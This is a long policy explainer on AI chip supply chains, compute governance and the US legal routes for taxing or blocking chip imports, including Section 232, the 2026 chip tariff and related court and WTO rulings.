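# Tariffs and other trade measures on AI chips, and what they can do for compute governance

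## How are AI chips made, and why does compute governance depend on them?

An AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, is a processor built to train or run large AI models, such as Nvidia's H200. American companies design most of these chips and Asian factories make most of them, and governments have begun to use trade measures to change where the factories are. In January 2026 the United States put a tariff on a narrow class of AI chips, after finding that its reliance on imported semiconductors threatened national security. It has said it may impose a much broader one.

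AI policy researchers want to use the same chips for a different purpose. They propose to govern AI through the chips and data centres it runs on, an approach called compute governance. Both projects depend on how the chips are made and who handles them along the way. The account below is current as of early October 2026.

### From a design to a server

A finished AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists three critical inputs: the logic die, which does the calculations; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the die and feeds it data; and advanced packaging, which joins them.

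The first stage is design, which produces files but no physical product. The four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) are all American. Google has long worked with Broadcom on its TPU chips, and Amazon's chip unit uses outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip for its Trainium line.

The files go to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry prints circuits onto a wafer, a 12-inch silicon disc that yields dozens of AI dies. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer on the 3-nanometre process costs about $20,000. (The nanometre figure labels a manufacturing generation; smaller is newer.) Leading AI chips use the generations at 5 nanometres and below, and Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan's TSMC has about 90 percent of world capacity for these, with a range of 85 to 95 percent. TSMC has a smaller share of the whole foundry business, which includes older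 processes for less advanced chips. Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, puts that share at 75 percent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6 percent for South Korea's Samsung and 5 percent for China's SMIC.

The memory comes from different factories. According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), three companies held the whole HBM market in the second quarter of 2026. SK Hynix had 50 percent, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, after rounding. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is American. SK Hynix had 64 percent a year earlier, so market shares can change quickly even while the same three companies remain the suppliers.

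Packaging joins the die and memory. Virtually all high-end AI chips use a TSMC packaging method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which first attaches the chip to an interposer, a thin layer of wiring, and then bonds the interposer to the substrate, the base of the finished package. Mistakes at this stage are expensive because they can ruin the die and memory as well as the package.

Packaging and memory, more than wafers, limited how many AI chips the world could make in 2025. Epoch AI infers this from the fact that the four big designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. TSMC's best factories mostly make chips for other uses.

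TSMC has expanded those lines quickly, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Estimates for the end of 2026 differ. Epoch AI uses 90,000–110,000, while a Taiwanese press report relayed by the market-research firm TrendForce (2026) gives 120,000–140,000 for TSMC and another 50,000–60,000 for outside packagers. Nvidia has reserved over half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*. Until recently, TSMC outsourced mainly the second half of the procedure, the bonding to the substrate. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026) relays a report, from unnamed sources, that TSMC will now outsource more of the first half to contract packagers such as Taiwan's ASE. If that is right, more companies will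 soon be handling nearly finished AI chips.

Before packaging, technicians test the wafer and cut it into dies, which takes one to four weeks. After packaging, they assemble and test the complete chip. Epoch AI's model allows about ten weeks between a finished wafer and the sale of the chip. ASE is the largest contract packaging and testing company, and Amkor, an American firm, is the second largest, as The Tribune's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in US* notes.

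Most buyers receive AI chips already built into larger hardware. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 says that its data-centre products typically reach customers as modules, subsystems or whole racks, and lists server makers and system integrators among its direct customers. One of its Blackwell systems combines 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors in a liquid-cooled design. Much of the assembly for the American market happens in Taiwan and Mexico. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts server exports to the United States in 2025 at $86 billion from Taiwan and $80 billion from Mexico, including many servers with no AI chips. A technology-industry association supported the paper, which argues against broad chip tariffs.

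### What the United States has and what it lacks

Design is the only one of these steps that the United States does at full scale. According to CSIS, US factories hold about 12 percent of the world's capacity for making chips of all kinds, but this figure is a poor measure of capacity for AI chips because it combines old and new manufacturing processes.

The main site to watch for AI chips is the large campus TSMC is building in Arizona. The first factory there makes 4-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's Blackwell. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that this factory was increasing output and adding to TSMC's profits. The second factory should receive its equipment in the last quarter of 2026 and begin mass production in 2027. Equipment for the third is due in September 2027, and the fourth is still at the site preparation stage.

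Arizona can now produce the die, but it cannot yet turn dies into AI chips in any quantity, so for now they depend on packaging capacity that is mostly in Asia. TSMC has announced two packaging plants for the campus, and Amkor is building its own packaging and testing site in the state. In June 2026 the two companies announced a ten-year agreement under which TSMC will buy packaging and testing services from Amkor. Amkor's chief executive described the deal as a step towards giving customers "a full U.S. supply chain", which suggests that they do not have one today.

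Memory is further behind. Micron is American, but the expansions it pointed to when it reported its results in June 2026 were in Asia. They were a new plant in Taiwan, which should start shipping in mid-2027, and a packaging site in Singapore, which will add to its HBM output from the first half of that year, according to Kim (2026), in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중”*. Some server assembly is moving to the United States. Nvidia says that its supply chain is mainly concentrated in Asia and that it is expanding into the United States and Latin America, at a pace that depends on how fast local manufacturers can grow.

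### Tariffs, codes and export controls

A chip or its parts may therefore cross several borders before anyone uses the chip, and a government can intervene at each crossing.

A tariff is a tax that importers pay on goods entering a country. An ad valorem duty is a tariff set as a percentage of the good's value, so at 25 percent the importer of a $200,000 server owes $50,000. The amount owed therefore depends on which value the government taxes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*, the United States in 2025 taxed the steel and aluminium inside goods such as motorcycles and lawn mowers, then in April 2026 switched to taxing the full value of goods made substantially from those metals. A duty on servers could likewise apply to the chips alone or to the whole machine.

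A tariff classification code is the number that customs law assigns to a type of good, and it determines which duty applies. American metal tariffs apply to a finished product only if its code appears on an official list, and CSIS notes that the April 2026 revision explicitly excluded the circuit boards that carry AI chips. Customs classifies the article that crosses the border, so a chip imported inside a server falls under the server's code. CSIS estimates that roughly 80 percent of the chips the United States imports arrive inside other products. Trade data therefore understate US chip imports, putting them at about 3 percent of the world's chips, while CSIS infers a true share of about 15 percent.

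An export control is a rule that requires exporters to get a government licence before they send a good or technology to certain countries or users. The government can stop a shipment altogether by refusing the licence, whereas a tariff makes the shipment more expensive when it is imported.

### Why chips are the handle

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) sets out the standard case for compute governance. AI systems need data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to take back, but chips are physical objects, so whoever controls the supply can withhold them. The paper calls this excludability. It adds that large AI projects are detectable, because they need thousands of specialised chips in one place and a great deal of electricity; that computing power is quantifiable; and that a few firms dominate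 key steps of the supply chain. Because of these properties, the paper argues, a government could, among other things, see who is building what and influence who gets to build it.

Chip manufacturing is still highly concentrated. By TrendForce's count, TSMC's share of foundry revenue rose from 64.4 percent in 2024 to 69.9 percent in 2025 (Focus Taiwan, 2026), and then to 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (TrendForce, *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26*, 2026). The concentration is not complete, because China has its own foundry, SMIC, and its own AI chip designer, Huawei. A scheme that worked only through TSMC and its customers could miss the chips they make.

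AI chips are quantifiable, at least in the sense that outsiders can estimate the world's stock without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used earnings reports, company disclosures and press coverage to estimate a stock equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, based on peak operations per second. By May 2026 the estimate had grown to around 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The chips in the earlier count would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City, which also supports the point that AI chips are detectable.

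But an estimate of the total does not track individual chips. Epoch AI infers the total from revenue and assumed prices. Its figures for TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 were 4 to 13 percent higher than those of another analyst, SemiAnalysis, depending on the quarter. That is good agreement for market research, but a 10 percent error on 15 million chips would be 1.5 million chips. Nvidia says that hundreds of thousands of chips can work together as one computer, so an error of that size could leave several such computers unaccounted for.

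Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so a regulator could learn a lot from five companies. Everyone else's 29 percent would be more than four million H100-equivalents.

### Monitoring and verification

A government that wants to govern AI through chips may need both monitoring and verification. Monitoring means counting chips and locating them. Verification means checking that a party keeps to a rule or an agreement without relying on its word, which for AI usually requires finding out what the chips are being used for. An inspector could check 10,000 serial numbers in a data centre without learning whether the machines were answering customers' questions or training a model that an agreement forbids.

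*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments can be confident nobody is secretly developing dangerous AI if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. They need to do both, because a register shows only where chips are, not how they are used, and even perfect monitoring of declared data centres is of little use if a tenth of the world's chips are missing.

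The same work mentions two developments that could make compute governance less dependent on knowing where today's chips are. AI might move to other types of hardware, so that a register of today's chips would cover less and less of the hardware that matters. Or strong controls built into the chips themselves might let governments regulate their use without knowing their location. Unless one of these happens, someone has to find the chips, and the policies that already apply to them at borders are a natural place to look for help.

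Tariffs and import bans change the price or legality of an import. Compute governance requires knowledge of chips, or control over them, for years after they clear customs. Trade measures might provide some of this directly, through what importers must declare and prove, or indirectly, by moving factories to places where a government can more easily inspect them.

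## Which laws let a government tax or block chip imports, and what limits them?

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs, so a president who wants to tax imported chips in peacetime must use a law in which Congress has delegated that power. The choice of law determines how high the tariff can go, how long it can last and how easily importers can get a court to strike it down. The choice mattered in 2026, when courts rejected two sets of global tariffs within three months while the national-security tariffs, including the one on AI chips, stayed in place. This account covers events up to 4 December 2026.

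### Section 232, step by step

The legal basis for the US chip tariff is Section 232 of the *Trade Expansion Act of 1962*. The head of any federal department or agency can request an investigation, an interested party such as a manufacturer can apply for one, or the secretary of commerce can start one without a request. The secretary must begin the investigation immediately and notify the secretary of defense. In practice, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security conducts the investigation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962* (2026). The bureau also runs US export controls on chips.

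The secretary has 270 days to report to the president on whether the quantity or circumstances of the imports "threaten to impair the national security". Either is enough, so a modest volume of imports could qualify as a threat if, for example, all of it came from one vulnerable island.

Subsection (d) lists what the secretary and the president must consider. The defence factors are how much domestic production the military will probably need, whether domestic industry can supply it, whether the workers, materials and equipment are available, and what investment the industry would need to grow. The economic factors are how foreign competition affects individual industries, and any serious unemployment or loss of skills, investment or government revenue that follows when imports displace domestic goods. The list is open-ended and the law does not define national security, so the secretary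 can find a threat without showing that the armed forces are short of anything. The chip finding relied partly on the needs of commercial industry.

If the secretary finds no threat, the matter ends. If he finds one, the president has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and, if so, what to do and for how long. He then has 15 days to carry out the decision, and he must send Congress his reasons within 30 days of making it. In the chip case, the process took less than a month from the president's receipt of the report. He received it on 22 December 2025 and signed the proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), on 14 January. The duty took effect the next day.

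The remedy under Section 232 is whatever action the president judges necessary to "adjust" imports of the article and its derivatives. The law sets no maximum rate or expiry date, and the action doesn't have to be a tariff. The Congressional Research Service records that earlier presidents used Section 232 to embargo some petroleum imports and charge fees on others, and that the United States responded to a finding on machine tools by negotiating limits on other countries' exports. Under the same wording, a president could try to ban imports of a category of AI chips.

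Congress kept little control over Section 232 actions. In 1980 it created a special procedure for cancelling them, but only for petroleum. To cancel a chip tariff, Congress would have to pass an ordinary law, probably over the president's veto. Getting access to the evidence can also take years, because the secretary must publish the unclassified parts of the report but has no deadline. When the first Trump administration held back its report on car imports, Congress passed a law in December 2019 ordering publication within 30 days. The Biden administration published the report in 2021.

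Section 232 was little used for most of its history. The Congressional Research Service counts 24 investigations or related actions between 1962 and 1995, of which eight found a threat, seven of them about petroleum. Only two investigations followed between 1995 and 2017. The second Trump administration had launched 13 by September 2026 and announced the results of nine, all of which found a threat. That is less surprising given that officials choose which products to investigate, and some investigations end without a tariff. Headlines from October 2026 listed beside Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs Today* (2026), a trade-law bulletin, report no Section 232 tariffs on robotics and industrial machinery, and none for now on wind turbines. But the need for a threat finding rarely stops a president who wants to act, and a court is more likely to do so, if anything does.

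### How far courts have let presidents go

The remedy clause in Section 232 does not mention tariffs, but in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), the Supreme Court held that "adjusting" imports can include charging for them. President Ford had raised the licence fees on imported oil, and the challengers argued that the law allowed only direct limits on quantity, such as quotas. The Court reasoned that a fee, like a quota, reduces imports, because it makes foreign oil more expensive. It also rejected the argument that Congress had handed over its power without enough guidance, since the president can act only after a finding of threat and has a list of factors to weigh.

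After the steel tariffs of 2018, a trade group called the American Institute for International Steel revived the argument about excessive delegation. It lost in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Algonquin*, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case (Steel Market Update, 2021).

Importers then argued that the president had missed the law's deadlines. In August 2018, five months after imposing a 25 percent tariff on steel, President Trump doubled the rate for Turkey. Transpacific Steel, an importer, argued that this was too late because he had 90 days to decide and 15 to act, and both periods had ended. The US Court of International Trade, which specializes in customs disputes, agreed. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one in *Transpacific Steel v. United States* (2021). The majority reasoned that an "action" can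 be a plan carried out over time, so the deadlines require the president to start promptly but let him adjust the plan if the first step falls short. The later step must still serve the goal of the original finding, and the court left open the possibility of challenging a finding that had become outdated.

*PrimeSource Building Products v. United States* applied the same reasoning to new products. In January 2020, nearly two years after the original proclamation, the president extended the steel tariff to derivative products such as nails without a new investigation. PrimeSource, which imports steel nails, won in the trade court in April 2021. A lobbyist for metal users told Steel Market Update that the ruling was "limited to the procedural issue" and did not address delegation. The Federal Circuit reversed the ruling in 2023. It reasoned that the extension to nails was part of the original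 plan because it closed a gap through which importers were avoiding the tariff. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

These rulings matter because the first chip tariff covers so few chips. Under *PrimeSource*, the president could extend it to more kinds of chip, or to more machines that contain them, without restarting the process. The January 2026 proclamation was evidently written with these rulings in mind, since it describes Section 232 as authority for a "plan of action, with adjustments over time".

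An importer would find it even harder to challenge the finding that chip imports threaten national security. The Federal Circuit reviews a president's Section 232 action only for a clear misreading of the law, a significant breach of procedure, or action beyond the power Congress delegated. It does not reweigh the evidence, so a company with excellent data showing that chip imports pose no threat would probably still lose.

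### What the president can do after the 180 days

Section 232 sets a separate deadline for negotiations. If the president chooses to negotiate an agreement restricting trade in the article, and he has no agreement after 180 days or the agreement does not work, he "shall take such other actions" as he thinks necessary. If he decides to do nothing more, he must publish that decision and his reasons.

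The January 2026 proclamation ordered negotiations over chips alongside the narrow tariff, so the 180 days ended on 13 July 2026. The secretary recommended a broader tariff, known as phase two, which would come after the negotiations. An importer facing the phase two tariff could argue that the power to impose it ran out in July.

The text weighs against that argument. It sets a date after which the president must do something more, but no date when his power to act ends. In the proclamation, the president reads the law as letting him take other actions he deems necessary, "including if" no agreement exists within 180 days, so he could have acted before July as well as after it. The importer's best reply is that every other step in Section 232 has a short deadline, and it would be odd for Congress to hurry the president to a decision and then let him keep the power in reserve for years. But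 the majority in *Transpacific* rejected a similar argument about the 90 days.

Practice also favours the president. In May 2019 President Trump responded to the finding on cars by choosing negotiations. The 180 days ended that November, and he had neither imposed the broader tariff nor published a decision against one. In March 2025, more than five years later, he imposed a 25 percent tariff on cars, citing the 2019 investigation and updated information from Commerce. An administration's willingness to act this late does not show that the delay was lawful.

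*Transpacific* left open whether findings can become too old to support a tariff, and that question could matter more for chips than for steel. Markets for AI hardware change quickly, so a tariff imposed in 2028 on findings from December 2025 would rest on an outdated description of the industry. Under the Federal Register text of the proclamation, the secretary must keep monitoring imports and report by 1 July 2026 on the market for data-centre chips, which offers some protection. If a court still thought the findings too old, Commerce could open a new investigation, which would delay the tariff by at most the 270 days allowed for an investigation plus the time the president took to decide.

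### Derivative products and exemptions in court

Courts have upheld the power to tax derivative products, so importers now dispute how customs officials use it. Large sums are at stake because the tariffs cover so many products. In August 2025 alone, the administration added 407 tariff codes to the list of steel and aluminium derivatives (Diaz, 2026, *Section 232 Valuation In A Gray Area*).

Express Fasteners, an Illinois importer of screws, sued in January 2026. According to International Trade Insights' *Fastener Importer Disputes CBP's Valuation Methodology for Section 232 Tariffs* (2026), the company accepts that its screws owe a steel duty. It objects that published guidance limited the 50 percent duty to the value of the steel, while Customs and Border Protection began to charge it on the full value of the screws, including machining. For a $100 box of screws containing $40 of steel,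 the duty would be $20 under the guidance and $50 under the agency's method.

The full-value rule came from an internal customs memo about articles made wholly of steel or aluminium, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Importers Should Act to Preserve Right to Refund of Section 232 Tariffs*. Express argues that officials had to publish the rule for comment before they could lawfully apply it as binding. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Section 232 Tariffs Being Challenged in Court* describes a further claim that the memo bypassed the rulings and published answers customs normally uses to settle such questions.

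The president's change to the valuation rules took effect on 6 April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Updates for Importers on IEEPA Refunds and Section 232 Metals* (2026), so the suit matters mainly for refunds on older shipments. The same dispute could still arise over servers if a future chip tariff taxed only the chips inside them. Someone would have to value those chips, and an importer could contest the method if officials had never published it.

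Exemptions also lead to lawsuits. Under the old steel tariff, a company could ask Commerce to exclude a product that American mills did not make. A 2026 U.S. Court of International Trade opinion, in a case brought by Mirror Metals, describes the procedure: a domestic producer could object, the two sides exchanged rebuttals, one Commerce agency made a recommendation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security decided. In August 2026 the court ordered Commerce to reconsider refusals that rested on an objector's "vague statements" (McLoone 2026, *Steel Tariff Exemption Denial Lacks Backing, Trade Court Says*).

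That ruling helps only where an exemption process exists. *Trade Court Backs Gov't Block Of Aluminum Tariff Exclusions* (Moroses, 2026) reports that the cable maker Prysmian lost a case over aluminium exclusions in February 2026 because the president had already abolished the process. Importers of AI chips face a similar risk, since their duty depends heavily on exemptions for particular uses. A court may make officials apply an exemption properly while it lasts, but it probably will not make the president keep it.

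### Why the emergency-powers ruling left Section 232 standing

President Trump based his widest tariffs of 2025 on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It lets a president "regulate" importation after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. Trump relied on that word to tax imports from almost every country. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their own rulings, so the tariffs stayed in effect (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

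On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The majority noted that the act lists many powers but does not mention duties, and that the government could not name any law in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. IEEPA also applies to "importation or exportation", and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so reading "regulate" to include taxation would make part of the act unconstitutional.

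The six justices did not fully agree on their reasons. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to use clear words when it gives an official an extraordinary power. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

The government had cited *Algonquin* to argue that if "adjust the imports" in Section 232 can cover fees, "regulate importation" in IEEPA can cover tariffs. The majority replied that the two laws differ. Section 232, as it stood in 1976, let the president take such action "as he deems necessary", and IEEPA has no comparable language. Section 232 also refers to an existing "duty or other import restriction" in its first subsection, so it is natural to read the rest as covering duties. The ruling therefore left in place *Algonquin* and the legal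 basis for the steel, car and chip tariffs.

The opinion contains some hints that challengers will use. The majority refused to extend what it called *Algonquin*'s expressly "limited" holding. In a footnote joined by only two other justices, Roberts describes *Algonquin* as a case about "sector-specific" fees. He also cites Section 232 as an example of a proper delegation, because the president can act only after an investigation and a finding. A tariff on AI chips easily fits that description, but a tariff on every product with a chip in it, from cars to washing machines, would be much harder to call sector-specific. An importer could argue that the president was using a chip investigation to rebuild a general tariff. Challengers also have a minor textual argument, because Congress reworded the remedy clause in 1988 and the exact phrase that the majority quoted is no longer there. However,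 the present text still leaves the action to "the judgment of the President", and the Federal Circuit in *Transpacific* did not think that the rewording had narrowed his power.

The ruling also left IEEPA available for uses other than taxation. The majority cited presidents who had used it to block imports, such as diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone. The trade court has since let the president rely on the act to end duty-free entry for low-value parcels, according to Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break*. A president could therefore still use IEEPA to block imports of certain chips, but not to impose even a 1 percent tariff on them.

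On the day of the ruling, the president tried to replace the lost tariffs by announcing a 10 percent global tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That law allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days, after which Congress must approve an extension, according to PBS's *Federal court hears new case against Trump's latest global tariffs*. It also requires a large and serious balance-of-payments deficit. In May the trade court ruled, two to one, that the proclamation had instead described trade and current-account deficits, which are not what Congress meant by "balance-of-payments deficits" in 1974, according to Talking Points Memo's *Court Permanently Blocks Trump's Newest Tariffs, Orders More Tariff Refunds* (2026).

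Only two businesses and Washington State benefited from the ruling, because they had paid the duty themselves. The court dismissed the claims of more than 20 other states, which had argued that they bore the cost through higher prices, as Carolina Journal reports in *Court rejects Trump tariffs, dismisses claims from NC and most states*. An appeals court then paused the ruling, and the tariff expired in July with the appeal still open. Two more companies sued on 2 December to recover the money for everyone who had paid, according to The Straits Times' *US companies sue for US$31 billion in tariff refunds*.

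The administration then imposed country-by-country tariffs under Section 301 of the same act. After investigating 59 countries and the European Union, it gave forced labour as its main ground (Greenberg Traurig, *US Trade Update*, 2026). Small businesses, including the toymaker that had won in February, sued again in July (Axios, *Small businesses launch new Trump tariff challenge*, 2026). Two of the importers argue that the administration never properly established its case against each country (News From The States, *Trump used impossible foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say*, 2026). A group of states has also sued, though earlier Section 301 tariffs survived in court (JURIST, *Multistate coalition files lawsuit in CIT challenging Trump administration global tariffs*, 2026). The trade court heard arguments in late September and had not ruled by 4 December (El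 Financiero, *Los aranceles vencidos de Trump enfrentan una demanda por reembolsos*, 2026).

The refunds give governments a reason to care which law they use. The United States is returning more than $166 billion in emergency tariffs, and El Financiero reports that over $130 billion had been processed by early December. A chip factory takes years to pay for itself, so a company deciding whether to build one will give less weight to a tariff that a court might soon cancel. Section 232 has the best record in court of any broad tariff law, so a tariff based on it gives the company a stronger reason to build.

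### The other routes

Several other laws let a government tax or block chip imports. The table leaves out details that rarely matter for AI hardware. Its definitions of the main tariff laws draw on The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026).

| Authority | What starts it | Required finding | Remedy | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 232 (1962) | Commerce investigation, on request or unprompted | Imports threaten to impair national security | Tariffs, quotas, fees, bans or negotiated limits; no maximum rate | 270 days to report, 90 to decide, 15 to act; no expiry |
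| Section 301 (1974) | Petition, or the US Trade Representative's own investigation | An unfair foreign practice burdens US commerce | Tariffs or other import restrictions; no maximum rate | Usually 12 months to decide; ends after four years unless a beneficiary asks for more |
| Section 122 (1974) | Presidential proclamation | A serious international payments problem, such as a large balance-of-payments deficit | Tariff of up to 15 percent, or quotas | 150 days unless Congress extends it |
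| Section 337 (1930) | Usually a company's complaint to the US International Trade Commission | An unfair import practice, usually infringement of a patent that a US industry uses | Order that bars the goods | Usually 16 to 18 months to decide; a patent order lasts until the patent expires |
| Antidumping and countervailing duties (1930) | Usually a petition from a US industry | Unfairly low prices or foreign subsidies, plus harm to that industry | Duty that offsets the low price or subsidy | Roughly 12 to 18 months to decide; review every five years |
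| IEEPA (1977) | Declaration of a national emergency | An unusual and extraordinary foreign threat | Blocking or banning imports, but no tariffs | Emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it |
| Information-technology supply-chain rules (2019 order) | Commerce review | Technology linked to a "foreign adversary" poses an undue or unacceptable risk | Ban, or conditions on the deal | No expiry |
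| Chip procurement ban (2022) | Act of Congress | None; the law names the companies | Federal agencies may not buy the covered products | Starts December 2027; no expiry |

Section 301 comes closest to Section 232 in strength, and the United States has already used it against Chinese chips. Unlike Section 232, it requires an unfair foreign practice, so it is less suited to moving factories. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips because TSMC is good at making them, which is not an unfair practice.

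Section 337 can do serious harm to a single company. In 2019 the American foundry GlobalFoundries asked the International Trade Commission to bar products containing TSMC-made chips that, it claimed, infringed its patents. Nvidia was among the companies named. The parties settled within about two months by licensing each other's patents, so the Commission never ruled. The law is seriously limited, however, because most chips enter the United States inside other products, which are harder to block. In *Kyocera Wireless v. ITC* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that an ordinary exclusion order could not stop imports of phones with infringing Qualcomm chips if the phone makers were not parties to the case. A complainant must therefore name the companies that import the finished products or meet the stricter test for an order covering all importers.

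Antidumping duties apply when a foreign company sells below a fair price, and countervailing duties apply when a foreign government subsidises the product. In both cases the Commission must also find that imports harm a domestic industry. *Trade Court Finds US Solar Coalition's Duty Challenge Moot* (McLoone, 2026) describes a recent dispute over that finding for Cambodian and Thai solar cells. In 2003 the United States put a countervailing duty of about 44 percent on memory chips from Hynix, now SK Hynix. AI chips are a less promising target because buyers complain that they are too expensive, and harm to American factories would be hard to prove when there are almost none.

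These duties can be very high, but they apply only to a stated product from a stated country. Importers pay a combined rate of about 221 percent on trailer chassis from China. Mondaq's *Importers Of Chassis Made Outside China With Chinese Parts* (2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 the trade court refused, for the second time, to let Commerce apply the orders to Chinese parts welded into chassis in Vietnam. AI chips combine work from several countries, so a duty tied to one country could easily fail to cover them or be avoided.

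The supply-chain rules and the procurement ban target particular suppliers. Under a 2019 executive order based on IEEPA, Commerce can prohibit deals involving information technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of foreign adversaries, which include China. It used the rules in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software. The Supreme Court's ruling does not undermine the rules, because they impose prohibitions, not tariffs. The procurement ban, in Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023, will stop federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from the Chinese foundry SMIC or the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Private buyers can still buy these electronics, but a supplier that sells the same server to the government and to banks may find it simpler to drop the Chinese parts for both.

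An obscure provision, Section 233, which follows Section 232 in the U.S. Congress text, lets the president restrict the imports of anyone who violates a national-security export control. In principle, he could punish a chip smuggler by blocking the smuggler's other goods from the American market. But the section refers to controls under a 1979 act that Congress has since largely replaced, so it is doubtful that the section covers today's chip controls.

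### Zero-duty promises and the security exception

The United States has also promised other countries that it will not tax chips. Twenty-nine participants concluded the Information Technology Agreement in 1996, and it now has more than 80. Its members removed their duties on semiconductors, computers and the machines that make chips. A 2015 expansion added 201 products, including newer types of integrated circuit. The zero rates are legal maximums because each member wrote them into its schedule of commitments under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods at the World Trade Organization (WTO). They also apply to imports from every WTO member outside the agreement, including Mexico, a large supplier of servers.

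A 25 percent duty on such goods therefore breaks the commitment unless an exception applies. The United States relies on the national security exception in Article XXI of the GATT. It lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or if the country takes it in time of war or "other emergency in international relations". The US position is that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies, and that a panel has nothing to review once a government invokes it.

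WTO panels have held that they can review a country's claim that a trade measure protects its security. *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) concerned Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. The panel ruled that it could decide whether a war or emergency existed, because that is a matter of fact. It left countries wide freedom to decide what their security requires, provided that they act in good faith and the measure has some plausible connection to the threat. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency.

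In December 2022, WTO panels applied the same reading against the United States. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had challenged its Section 232 tariffs on steel and aluminium, and the panels found that the tariffs exceeded American commitments. They did not accept that a worldwide glut of steel was an emergency in international relations. Later that month, another panel rejected the security defence for American labelling rules on goods from Hong Kong, holding that an emergency must be something close to a breakdown in relations between states.

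A panel would probably have a mixed response to a chip tariff. The American case is stronger than it was for steel, because advanced chips go into weapons and a conflict over Taiwan would cut off most of the supply. But a feared future conflict is not obviously an emergency now. The exception for military supplies covers goods bound for armed forces, while most AI chips go to commercial data centres. The panel might also ask how a tariff protects security if it exempts the largest American users of the chips.

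A WTO panel's ruling would have little practical effect. The losing country can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. A panel report is not binding while under appeal, so an appeal suspends the case indefinitely. The United States appealed the reports on its steel and aluminium tariffs in January 2023, after announcing that it would not remove the tariffs because of them. An importer also cannot rely on a panel report in a US court, because the 1994 law that implemented the WTO agreements gives US statutes priority over them.

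Even a binding ruling against the United States would only let the winning countries raise their own tariffs on American goods. China and others did so in 2018 without waiting for a ruling, arguing that the US steel tariffs were really ordinary protection for a struggling industry, which WTO rules let trading partners retaliate against. A WTO panel ruled against China's retaliation in 2023, and China appealed to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

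## What did the US chip investigation find, and what does the 2026 tariff cover?

The US Commerce Department opened its Section 232 investigation into chips on 1 April 2025 and sent its report to the president on 22 December, five days before the legal deadline. About three weeks later, the president imposed a 25 percent tariff that in practice covers two models of AI chip, and he exempted almost every use an American buyer would have for them. As of late November 2026, he had not imposed the broader phase two tariff.

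### The investigation

The Commerce Department never precisely defined what it was investigating, according to *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent. The department's examples included bare wafers, older types of chip, the newest chips, and parts for chipmaking machines. This wide scope lets the president extend the tariff to most of the industry's products without a new investigation.

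The department published its request for comments on 16 April 2025. SIA (2025), a trade association whose members earn more than 99 percent of the American chip industry's revenue, replied that chips are historically a top US export and run a healthy trade surplus. But a country with a surplus in dollar terms can still depend on imports for the chips it needs most, because it cannot make them itself.

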